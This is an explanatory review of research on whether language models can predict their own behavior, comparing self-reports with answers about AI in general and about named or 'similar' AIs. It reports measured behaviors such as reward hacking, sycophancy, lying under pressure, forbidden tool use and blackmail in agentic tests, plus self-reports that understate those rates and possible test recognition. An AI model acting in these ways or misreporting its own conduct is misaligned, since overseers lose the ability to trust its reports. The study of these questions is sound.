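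Blandfort and Pawar did the same for the other tests and averaged the correlations over all combinations of model and test. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations, nine because the model never showed the behavior and six because the measured rates were too noisy. They also wrote down 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, before they scored any prediction on the held-back data. With 15 ways of making predictions and nine tests, some comparison would probably have favored self-knowledge by chance, and writing down the expected outcomes in advance made it harder to pick out that comparison afterward.

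### The main correlations

| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | From the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about "you" | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Other models' measured behavior, averaged, had a correlation of 0.53 with the behavior of the model in question.

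With the exact items, answers about "you" scored 0.03 lower than answers about AI in general (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). The data are consistent with a small disadvantage, no difference or a very small advantage for asking about "you". Blandfort and Pawar had decided beforehand that an advantage of 0.05 or more would count against their claim that asking about AI in general instead of "you" loses nothing.

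Showing a model its own measured rates in other conditions helped much more than changing the subject of the question. It raised the correlation between the model's predictions and its behavior from 0.04 to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't one of the models under test, reached 0.28 when it predicted the same behavior from the same records. Describing how the researchers would measure the behavior, without showing the items, did not help.

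The self-reports may be weak because models interpret the short descriptions as referring to different situations from those in the test, and answer correctly about those other situations. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same descriptions, ran the models on them, and compared the self-reports with the resulting behavior. On sycophancy, the self-reports didn't match behavior in either the original test or the new scenarios. On a test of cheating for points, their correlation with behavior was 0.18 in the original test and −0.02 in the new scenarios. They fit the new scenarios better only on DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, where the correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.35 in the original test. Misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the weak result on DiscrimEval, but not in general.

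### Where a null result is informative

How much a tie between the two questions means depends on each test's noise ceiling and model-specific share. To find the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar simulated each measurement twice, treating the measured rates as the true ones, and correlated the two sets of results. They repeated this 300 times and took the square root of the average correlation. If the average were 0.64, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.8. They left out combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the typical remaining case, the item-informed answers about "you" reached 27% of the ceiling, so measurement noise explains only a small part of their weakness.

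The two kinds of item-informed answer scored about the same on exam accuracy. The model-specific share there is only about 0.04, so they would score about the same whether or not the model has self-knowledge. Where the share is large, a self-report could score much higher than a general belief, so a tie is better evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge or doesn't use it.

The results for the separate tests, with the exact items in view, were as follows:

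| Test | Behavior measured | Conditions | "You" | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | Answering MMLU questions correctly | 23 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | 23 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer under pushback | 23 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 9 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
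| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by age, race or gender | 33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Airline, forbidden actions | Breaking the airline's policy for a customer | 7 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Airline, hand-offs | Passing the customer on to a human | 7 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

DiscrimEval is probably the most informative of these. Its model-specific share is 0.76, it has 33 conditions for each model, and the two questions tied. But Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out five of the twelve model settings there because of noise.

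The airline tests also have large shares, about 0.97 for forbidden actions and 0.69 for hand-offs, and the answers about "you" were ahead by 0.20 on both. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but with only seven conditions, a single model's correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Other models' averaged answers about themselves also reached 0.24 and 0.21, so the model's own answers had no clear advantage. The models saw only the opening of each airline conversation, which makes the outcome hard to predict even for a model that knows itself well.

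PropensityBench shifts the average in the other direction. When models had only a description of the situation, every model said in every condition that it would not use the forbidden tool. Even when they could see the items, their answers about themselves predicted almost nothing. Without this test, the average difference between the two questions would be about zero instead of −0.03. The two questions tie overall because the generic question's large advantage on this test is averaged with smaller differences in both directions on the others.

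### Taking "you" out of the description too

In the main study, the generic-subject question came after a description that still addressed the model as "you". A model that had just read about "your answer" might have worked out what it would do itself and given that figure for AI agents in general. If so, the two questions would do equally well because both were answered with a self-report. The generic question also had an extra introduction and asked about 100 different agents instead of 100 similar situations. Its advantage when models had only a description might therefore not come from the change of subject.

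Blandfort and Pawar tested both possibilities with the six smaller models. They rewrote the descriptions so that "you" no longer appeared before the question, then combined each version with each subject. In one version, for example, the model read about "an AI assistant" whose user disagrees with its answer, and the question was how often "a typical capable AI assistant" would change it. The only difference in the matching version was that the final question was about "you". The correlations with the models' behavior were:

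| Information and wording | Question about "you" | Question about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description addresses "you" | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Description is about an AI assistant | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Exact items, introduction addresses "you" | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Exact items, introduction is about an AI assistant | 0.37 | 0.38 |

With "you" removed from the description, asking about "you" instead of AI in general changed the correlation by 0.01 (interval −0.06 to 0.08). With the exact items, it changed by −0.01 (interval −0.08 to 0.06).

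The first of these results is weak evidence because the answers to both questions barely predicted behavior, so the scores would have been close whatever the questions were about. The rewritten description lowered the generic question's score from 0.19 to 0.06, and Blandfort and Pawar call it a worse prompt. The item-informed result is more convincing because the answers did predict behavior to some extent, and the second-person wording still made little difference.

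But even the rewritten version showed the model the original test item, such as a chemistry question followed by a user's objection. A model can work out its own reply to that exchange whether the question is about "you" or about an AI assistant. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the word "you" led models to report on themselves, but it does not rule out that the test items did.

In the first row of the table, the generic question had an advantage of 0.08 even though only the final question differed. Adding the extra introduction and the group of 100 agents barely changed the generic question's score, which was 0.18. So neither addition explains the advantage.

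Asking about AI in general instead of "you" seems to have changed the kind of answer the models gave. In the versions whose description addressed "you", 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI in general. Models gave the same answer in every condition, and so scored zero, in 29% of model-test combinations when the question was about themselves and 12% when it was about AI in general.

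Blandfort and Pawar read the items on which the two answers differed most. A model typically stated a policy of not engaging in the behavior in question when asked about itself, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI in general. In one of these estimates, the model reasoned that a typical assistant gives heavy weight to the user's confidence, and predicted 100. When models gave a figure between 0 and 100 for themselves, their reasoning was sometimes still about AI in general, such as "some instances of the AI would succumb".

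### Do the two answers contain the same information?

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the gap between a model's two answers correlates with its model-specific behavior. It should if the model uses information about how it differs from others when asked about "you". The correlation was close to zero in all four versions of the comparison (−0.03 to 0.05), and every confidence interval included zero. The largest positive correlation on any single test was 0.22, for sycophancy in one of the item-informed versions, but the correlation for exam accuracy in the same version was −0.14.

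The result counts against the idea that the word "you" gives access to extra self-knowledge. It doesn't rule out self-knowledge that both answers share, because that cancels out in the gap between them. The test also has little power when a model flatly denies the behavior, because if it answers 0% about itself throughout, the gap is just the negative of its generic answer.

The two kinds of answer were less alike than their equal accuracy suggests. Blandfort and Pawar compared them item by item, using the versions whose introduction addressed "you". The correlation between the two answers was 0.70 on DiscrimEval, 0.44 on exam accuracy, 0.26 on reward hacking, 0.23 on sycophancy and 0.03 on PropensityBench. The overall correlation, averaged over the items in each condition, was 0.43, and it rose to 0.59 in the versions without "you" in the introduction.

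Subtracting a constant amount of flattery from the answers about "you" would not produce the answers about AI in general, because the two put the conditions in different orders. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, at least for the questions based on descriptions. Models answered those very consistently when asked again, yet the two kinds of answer agreed even less on those questions.

Flattery could still have produced some of the disagreement by replacing varied answers with zeros. Suppose a model would answer 10%, 30% and 50% for three conditions without flattery, but reports 0%, 0% and 50% about itself. The zeros hide the difference between the first two conditions, and its answers no longer match the generic ones. In the item-informed versions whose introduction addressed "you", 27% of the pairs had a 0 about "you" and a higher figure for AI in general, while only 3% showed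 the reverse. Moderate agreement could therefore come from either a disguised self-report or two separate sources of information.

If the sources were separate and both useful, combining the answers should help. On the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose their prompts, the average of the two item-informed answers correlated with behavior at 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the generic answer alone. They think both answers reflect the same general knowledge. An unweighted average is a crude way to combine them, though, because whichever set of answers varies more has more influence on it.

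Some of the evidence supports self-knowledge. In partial correlations, self-reports based on a description added nothing detectable to the other models' average behavior (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14), but item-informed self-predictions added 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This contribution was positive in 52 of 87 combinations and came mainly from DiscrimEval (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). The researchers had predicted the DiscrimEval result but not the sycophancy result.

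The 0.12 isn't necessarily self-knowledge, since a careful reading of the items could also add something that the average lacks. Attributing it to self-knowledge would require showing that answers about AI in general add less. The contribution was too small to matter for predicting behavior overall. On the data used for choosing prompts, the other models' average behavior alone reached 0.61, while a learned combination of that average and the item-informed self-predictions reached 0.56. On DiscrimEval, the combination raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.53.

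### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-knowledge appears only in more capable models by comparing the three larger models with the six smaller ones on sycophancy, exam accuracy, reward hacking and DiscrimEval. The larger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Item-informed self-predictions scored 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones.

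The interval is too wide to conclude that size makes no difference. The data are still consistent with an improvement of 0.15, for example, which would be several times the average score of all self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to show that any improvement was smaller than 0.05, but couldn't. Across all twelve settings, models that were more accurate on the exam questions also tended to give better self-reports. The correlation was 0.48, but with so few settings, chance could easily produce it (*p* ≈ 0.12).

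The effect of reasoning is more informative, because it involves the same model with and without it:

| Change in correlation with reasoning on | Item-informed, "you" | Item-informed, AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.19 | +0.28 |

For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning improved the answers about AI in general more than the answers about "you". This suggests that the models used reasoning to work out what an assistant would do with the item, rather than drawing on knowledge specific to themselves. But the models had only a low level of reasoning, and more reasoning might have a different effect.

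Blandfort and Pawar could not make this comparison on some of the tests that matter most for safety. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let anyone die in the agentic misalignment test. Because the rate was 0% in every condition, the correlations cannot reflect a model's accuracy when it correctly predicts "never". The models may also have recognized the test and behaved better as a result, and the study did not control for that.

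### How strong is the evidence?

The figure of 0.35 for other models' averaged answers may not show that other models have more information about a model than it has about itself, because an average has an advantage over any single prediction: individual errors partly cancel out. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) used this effect by combining twelve language models' forecasts for questions from a forecasting tournament. The errors cancel only to the extent that the predictions are independent.

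We can estimate how much this matters here. Suppose *k* sets of answers, all on the same scale, each correlate at *r* with a model's behavior and at *ρ* with one another. Their average then correlates with the behavior at

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)).

Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.25 when they scored item-informed answers against the behavior of other models one at a time. The average of eleven such sets of answers would reach 0.35 if the sets correlated with one another at about 0.46. That level of agreement is plausible, since the smaller models' self-reports from descriptions correlated with one another at 0.38 on exam accuracy and 0.74 on DiscrimEval. The advantage of the average could therefore come entirely from errors canceling out, so it isn't evidence that one other model would predict a model better than the model predicts itself.

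Other models' measured behavior, at 0.53, has the same advantage and also comes from real tests. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate shared from model-specific behavior, and say it isn't a standard self-prediction has to beat. Comparing answers to the two questions avoids this problem, because the same model gives both the answers about itself and the answers about AI in general.

That comparison has a different weakness: four of the nine tests have only 7 to 10 conditions for each model, so individual correlations are very imprecise. Averaging over twelve settings helps less than it would if the settings were independent, because all twelve use the same seven airline situations, and one unusual situation could affect the results for every model. Blandfort and Pawar computed their intervals by resampling combinations of model and test as if these were independent, so the intervals probably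 understate the uncertainty about what new tests would show.

Averaging correlations could also hide some self-knowledge. On sycophancy, some models rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave in most. Such answers contain information about the model, but their negative correlations cancel out other models' positive ones. To recover this information, Blandfort and Pawar used some conditions to decide whether to reverse a model's answers on the rest. Across seven tests, the correction lowered the average for item-informed self-predictions from 0.22 to 0.17. It raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.35 on the sycophancy test in which models saw items from two subjects and chose the one where they would give in more. Reversed answers are therefore a problem on one test but don't explain the weak results overall.

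Of the 13 outcomes that Blandfort and Pawar had written down, nine held, one held in part and three failed:

- On the earlier data, models' answers had fitted their own behavior better than other models' behavior mainly on PropensityBench and exam accuracy. This pattern disappeared on the held-back data.
- The researchers had also tried to predict behavior by running models on newly written scenarios. Giving the scenario writer the exact test items had improved these predictions on the earlier data but not on the held-back data.
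- They could not show that any improvement in the larger models' self-reports was smaller than 0.05.

None of these failures reverses the link between the two questions. The first removes a possible sign of self-knowledge, but it also shows that patterns in the earlier data can disappear. The experiment with the rewritten descriptions and the comparison of the two answers both used the earlier data and only the six smaller models, so their results are less certain than the main correlations.

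All the tests were public, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. This should make behavior easier to predict from the answers to either question, so the low scores are, if anything, more surprising. But a model trained on a published account of how assistants behave on one of these tests could repeat that account in answer to both questions. For an unfamiliar behavior, it would have to answer on some other basis.

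Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" or "a typical capable AI assistant", never about "a similar AI". Their wording encourages models to make an estimate for a whole population, and the models' reasoning suggests that they often did. With "a similar AI", a model is encouraged to make a comparison with itself, and some models in the game-theory experiment did respond to such a hint. Adding "a similar AI" as a third subject to the experiment with the rewritten descriptions would test its effect here. If answers about "a similar AI" agreed with the answers about "you" more closely than the generic answers did, and also matched model-specific behavior better, the link between "you" and AI in general would not apply to that wording.

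## Do models use themselves as the example when they answer about other AIs?

If a model uses itself as the example when it answers about other AIs, its answers should match its own behavior better than they match other models' behavior. Researchers can test this by scoring each model's answers against every model's behavior.

### Whose behavior do the answers describe?

Blandfort and Pawar first did this with answers about "you", given with the exact test items in view. On the held-back data, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with another model's. (The 0.27 is a little above the 0.24 of the main results because this comparison skips models that gave the same answer in every condition.)

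A self-report should produce a much larger gap, even an inaccurate one. By the same reasoning as for the grammar judgments, if Model A's answers are a noisy report that correlates at *q* with its own behavior, they should correlate with Model B's behavior at about *q* × *s*, where *s* is the correlation between the two models' behavior. That leaves a gap of

*q* × (1 − *s*).

Here *q* is 0.27. The correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models was 0.53, which corresponds to roughly one third between any two single models. Random error in the measured rates lowers that figure, so a cautious value for *s* is 0.5. The gap should then be about 0.14, but Blandfort and Pawar found 0.02.

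This calculation is rough because it treats nine very different tests as one. Models have almost the same exam accuracy, so even a perfect self-report would fit a model's own behavior barely better than other models' behavior. But on PropensityBench, which tests whether models use a forbidden tool under pressure, the models' answers fitted other models' behavior better than their own by 0.11. The one exception Blandfort and Pawar mention is DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, but even there, self-reports based only on a description showed no advantage.

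The larger models did no better. Their answers matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, with a gap of −0.01 with reasoning off and 0.03 with it on.

The own-model advantage was about as large for answers about AI in general as for answers about "you". If that small advantage is real, it doesn't come from the word "you", and we would expect it if models relied slightly on their own case whichever AI the question was about. A question that names another model tests this more directly, because the researcher can compare the answer with that model's behavior.

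### Predictions about a named model

Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models about itself and the other five by name. In the first version, they gave the models only a description of the situation.

On PropensityBench, every model gave the same flat denial for every model named. On sycophancy, the answers differed slightly from one named model to another, but the differences didn't match the named models' actual behavior. The models clearly distinguished between the systems they were asked about only on exam accuracy. Across subjects, their answers about themselves by name correlated with their own accuracy at 0.16 on average, and their answers about the others correlated with the others' accuracy at 0.15. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was 0.07 when it answered about itself and between 0.29 and 0.50 when the other five models answered about it.

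In the second version, the models saw the exact items and predicted how a named model would do on them. The results for exam accuracy look at first like self-knowledge:

| Question put to Model A | Correlation with A's behavior | Correlation with B's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| How will Model A do on these items? | 0.41 | – |
| How will Model B do on these items? | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Models predicted their own behavior at 0.41 and other models' behavior at 0.21. When they answered about another model, their answers fitted their own behavior, at 0.28, better than that model's. Differences in how predictable the models are can't explain this, since each of the six served equally often as the model answering and as the model asked about.

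Blandfort and Pawar attribute the 0.28 to the processing a model does when it reads the items. To predict whether Model B will answer a chemistry question correctly, Model A has to read the question, which triggers much of the processing A would use to answer it. If that processing settles quickly on one option, A predicts that the question is easy for B too. The items are the same whichever model A is asked about, so A's own processing affects all its predictions.

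A teacher does something similar when she solves a problem herself to estimate how many of her students will solve it. Her estimate depends on what she finds hard, so someone who knew her weak spots could see their effect on the estimate. But she is trying to describe her students, and she may not notice that she is using herself as the example.

The leak would also explain why, in the first experiments on self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions matched its own behavior more often than they matched Llama's, even after it was trained on thousands of examples of Llama's behavior. In both cases the model was given a specific prompt.

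Blandfort and Pawar say that the leak accounts for most of the apparent self-knowledge, but their figures don't establish this directly. The first column of the table compares the same models' answers with the same behavior, and only the name in the question differs. Asking a model about itself instead of about Model B raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.41. That 0.13 increase is larger than the 0.07 by which the answers about B fit A's behavior better than B's.

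The increase could mean that a model's own name brings in extra self-knowledge, or that another model's name makes the answer a worse description of the model answering, because the model adjusts for what it has read about the other system. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because a question that named no model did nearly as well as one about the model itself. On the same development data for exam accuracy, item-informed answers about "you" had a correlation of 0.38 with the model's own behavior, and answers about AI in general had a correlation of 0.37. The prompts differed across these experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

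The result on PropensityBench was weaker. Models' answers about themselves by name correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior, and the leak alone gave a correlation of 0.25.

All of these figures come from the development data, which Blandfort and Pawar used to choose their prompts, and they ran the named-model experiments only there. In that data, the own-model advantage of answers about "you" was also concentrated on these two tests, at 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on exam accuracy. On the held-back data, those advantages fell to −0.11 and 0.03. This doesn't refute the leak, which concerns answers about other models and which nobody has measured on the held-back data. But the leak appeared on exactly the two tests where a closely related effect was unstable, and the evidence for it comes from six models.

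A leak also shows up on exam accuracy, even though only about 4% of the reliable variation there is specific to one model. One possible reason is that the 4% estimate treats the choice of 20 questions per subject as random noise. If three of those questions are unusually hard for a model, its prediction can reflect that because it sees the questions.

### Reading a record instead of the items

If a model has private information about itself, it might make better use of its own past record than of another model's. It might also get more from a bare list of its own rates than another model would, because it could interpret them using that private information.

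An earlier comparison in the same study couldn't test this properly. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models from their records better than they predicted themselves, but it may just have been better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore gave each of the six smaller models the measured rates of all six, labeled by model name, and had it predict each model's rates in other conditions. They did this on five tests and compared each model's predictions only with one another, not with those of other models.

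The correlation was 0.24 when models predicted from their own records and 0.25 when they predicted from other models' records. The average benefit of reading their own record was zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.02 across the separate tests. Telling a model whose record it was reading changed the correlation by only 0.01.

Claude Sonnet 4 also answered questions about the six models by name without seeing any record. It gave varied estimates where the six models had denied everything, but its estimates for different models were often nearly the same, with correlations of up to 0.82. The estimates fitted the named model no better than the others. So even a model that wasn't answering about itself described AI assistants in general when asked about a particular one.

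Unlike the named-model experiment, this one gave the model a record of rates and no item to answer, so the model's own processing of an item couldn't affect its prediction. Its predictions showed no trace of its own behavior. That behavior seems to leak into predictions only when the prompt includes the item.

That makes it the closest thing to a disguised self-report that researchers have found in questions about other AIs, but also limits its use. A question such as "How often would a similar AI give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer?" contains no item for the model to process. If an evaluator added sample exchanges, the answer might slightly reflect how this model would respond to them. But with correlations of 0.28 against 0.21, she couldn't separate that effect from the model's general estimate of which questions are hard.

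### How models play against AIs "like you"

None of these experiments used the words "a similar AI". The closest evidence on that wording comes from games, where a model's move depends on who it expects the other player to be.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, published in November 2025, reports an experiment with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and should say 33. A player who expects the others to say 33 should say 22, and so on down to 0. A lower guess suggests that the player expects the opponents to reason more deeply.

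The researcher gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in three versions that differed only in the opponents: humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model played each version 50 times. For 21 models, guesses were clearly lower against AIs than against humans. The median guess for these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

Averaged over the 21 models, the median guess fell by 15.6 points from humans to other AIs, but by only another 1.15 points from other AIs to AIs "like you". The text lists eight models with a lower median guess for AIs "like you" than for other AIs, but the full results table shows nine. The other twelve had a median of 0, the lowest possible guess, for both, though their average guesses still differed slightly. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 5.1 against other AIs and 0.9 against AIs "like you". Of the 21 models,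 20 had a lower average guess for AIs "like you".

The researcher concludes that these models are self-aware and rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. Part of that ranking follows from how he sorted the models. To count among the 21, a model had to guess lower against AIs than against humans, and its median guess against AIs "like you" couldn't be higher than its median guess against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite guessed 3 against other AIs and 15 against AIs "like you", the opposite of the ranking, and he classed it as not self-aware.

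A model could also guess closer to 0 against AIs "like you" because it expects them to think as it does, without rating them as more rational than other AIs. If all the players reason alike and settle on the same number, their best guess is 0, the only number equal to two thirds of itself.

The eight models whose median guess against AIs "like you" stayed above 0 did not use their own answer as the prediction for a similar AI. GPT-4o's median guess was 11. If it was aiming at two thirds of the average, it expected the others to guess about 16.5, but AIs like GPT-4o, given the same instructions, would also guess about 11. The same argument applies to the other seven models. All eight seem to have expected similar AIs to reason one step less deeply than they did.

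The experiment shows that "AIs like you" and "other AI models" can lead to different answers, so models either have at least slightly different beliefs about the two groups or are responding to the wording itself. It can't show that models introspect, because nobody compared their expectations with how similar AIs play. A model could instead have learned from its training text that newer AI systems play such games well, and taken "like you" to mean a newer system. The researcher acknowledges that the result comes from one game and may depend on the exact wording.

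### When a model learns how similar the other AI is

Models come closer to using themselves as the example when the cue is stronger. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told nine models that their similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%.

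Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the figure as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. On that reading, a model uses its own choice as evidence of the other player's, much as people do when they reasonably generalize from themselves.

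The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level. So the similarity cue leads some models, but not others, to reason from their own case.

Some models also responded to the cue when it carried no information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another version, Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the score. An evaluator who writes "a similar AI" could therefore prompt a model to generalize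 from itself without giving it any reason to. Still, choosing a move in a game is a different task from estimating a rate, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice.

### Which AIs count as similar?

Kundu and colleagues also tested which other models a model judges to be similar to itself. Five models read one another's answers and reasoning on four tests, without seeing their own, and each rated how similar the others were to itself. The researchers separately measured how often the models gave the same answers.

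The models always judged their similarity to be high, between 62% and 99%. Their measured agreement was also high on most tests. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, on which the models often gave different answers but still judged themselves to be much alike. When the researchers used the measured agreement on this exam as the similarity score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models defected almost every time. They cooperated much more often when the score came from their own judgments.

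The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged. They also fell when the researchers showed the answers without the reasoning. Models seem to have responded much more to a familiar style of explanation, which AI assistants largely share, than to the answers themselves. If a model counts nearly every AI assistant as similar to itself, its answer about "a similar AI" may differ little from its answer about AI assistants in general.

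An evaluator might try to be more specific by using the model's own name. Long and Teplica (2025) tested the effect of this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a game about contributing to a common pool. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally, so each player earned most by keeping everything, but the pair earned most if both contributed everything. They told a model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. In both cases, it was actually playing a different company's model.

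The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when the opponent had the model's own name. In the first study, the researchers repeated the rules every round and asked for reasoning. In the second, they reworded the instructions and did neither.

| Model | First study, both told to favor the common good | First study, both told to be selfish | Second study, both told to favor the common good | Second study, both told to be selfish |
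|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models gave less to a supposed copy of themselves when both had cooperative instructions, and more when both had selfish ones. (One passage in the paper describes a decrease for selfish instructions too, which contradicts the figures.) We would expect roughly these opposite shifts if a model assumed the copy would act less extremely than instructed, but in the second study the changes were much smaller and some went the other way. The model's own name affected its behavior, but not in a way that would let a researcher predict its answer to another question.

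Even its own name may not lead a model to think of itself. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4" and inferred that its opponent was "another AI", but it didn't remark that the name was its own.

Some models also give the wrong name when asked who they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey in which 102 models answered questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. Over a third identified as a different model at least once (the post gives both 36 and 38 as the number). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT once and DeepSeek once.

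One explanation is that these models trained on text written by or about other assistants. For a time, ChatGPT was almost the only well-known AI assistant, so a model with little information about its own identity could easily produce that name. Developers may also have trained some models on other models' output, which could pass on habits along with the name. The survey consisted mostly of single questions, and longer conversations might give different results.

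A model that gets its own name wrong may still predict its own behavior correctly. Kimi K2.5 could introduce itself as Claude and still correctly predict that it would continue a list of countries with "Togo". But the wrong name makes answers about "a similar AI" harder to interpret. If Kimi's answers about itself draw on descriptions of Claude, its answer about "a similar AI" might describe Claude too, and an evaluator who took that answer for a disguised self-report would be learning about another company's model.

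## Does asking about other AIs remove the flattering bias?

Asking a model about AI in general instead of about itself removes part of the flattering bias. Models give higher estimates of harmful behavior when the question is about other AIs, and on average those estimates understate what the models actually do by less. But the individual predictions are no more accurate, and flattery may not be the only reason the two answers differ.

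Blandfort and Pawar compared the levels of the two answers as well as their correlations with behavior. On the six tests of harmful behavior, such as lying or blackmail, models given only a description of the situation gave answers 15 percentage points lower about "you" than about "capable AI agents in general" (95% interval 11 to 19). When the models saw the exact test items, the difference was 9 points (7 to 12).

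The shift reversed for exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on a model. Models estimated their own accuracy at 7 points above that of AI in general when they had a description, and 2 points above when they saw the items. So the word "you" doesn't lower every estimate.

This analysis was not one of Blandfort and Pawar's prespecified outcomes. They added it after scoring the held-back data and call it descriptive. I still find the shift credible because it has the same direction on all six harmful tests, with and without the items.

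A difference between two answers doesn't show which of them is closer to the truth. The next table gives the signed bias of each, in percentage points (negative means too low):

| Test | "You", from a description | AI in general, from a description | "You", with exact items | AI in general, with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
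| Airline, forbidden actions | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |
| Airline, hand-offs to a human | −38 | −11 | −17 | −12 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 | +7 | +5 |
| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | −3 | −3 |

The models answered at temperature 0, while the behavior tests used their own sampling settings. This mismatch could shift the predicted levels relative to the measured ones, but it can't explain the difference between the two answers, because the models gave both at temperature 0.

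On most tests of harmful behavior, models' answers about AI in general were less biased than their answers about themselves. On PropensityBench, where models can use a forbidden tool under pressure, the answers about AI in general were still 35 points too low, so asking about other AIs removed little of the understatement there.

Asking about AI in general to avoid flattery can make answers much less accurate, as it did for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is supposed to reward. In this test, a model takes a multiple-choice exam that shows how many points each option earns, and on some questions the option with the most points is one the model believes to be wrong. The test measures how often the model picks that option. Given only a description of the test, models on average overstated this rate by 31 percentage points when asked about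 AI in general and understated it by 2 when asked about themselves.

The 2 points may hide large errors in both directions, because some models did not deny the behavior. On the development data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put its own rate at 75% on average and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 44%. When Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how they measured the behavior, which described it as picking the wrong answer for points, the figures fell to 0% and 8%. The models seem to have reported the behavior frankly only when the question didn't sound like an accusation.

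When models could see the test items in MASK, they overstated how often they lie by 15 points, the opposite of a flattering bias. They still gave a lower figure for themselves than for AI in general, so their answers about "you" were more accurate.

### Less bias, but no smaller error

Signed bias lets overestimates cancel underestimates. The *average absolute error* does not, because it measures how far the predictions miss in either direction.

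Suppose a model gives in to users on 20% of history questions and 40% of law questions. When asked about itself, it answers 0% for both subjects, so its signed bias (the average of its errors) is −30 points and its average absolute error is 30 points. When asked about AI in general, it answers 60% for history and 10% for law. Those errors are +40 and −30 points, so the signed bias is only +5 points, but the average absolute error is 35 points.

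Something similar happened in the study:

| Source of the prediction | Signed bias (points) | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "You", from a description | −19 | 25 |
| AI in general, from a description | −7 | 27 |
| "You", with exact items | −9 | 23 |
| AI in general, with exact items | −2 | 24 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | −1 | 18 |

Blandfort and Pawar give no intervals for these errors, so I wouldn't treat a difference of one or two points as an advantage for asking about "you". But I see no evidence here that answers about AI in general match a model's behavior more closely.

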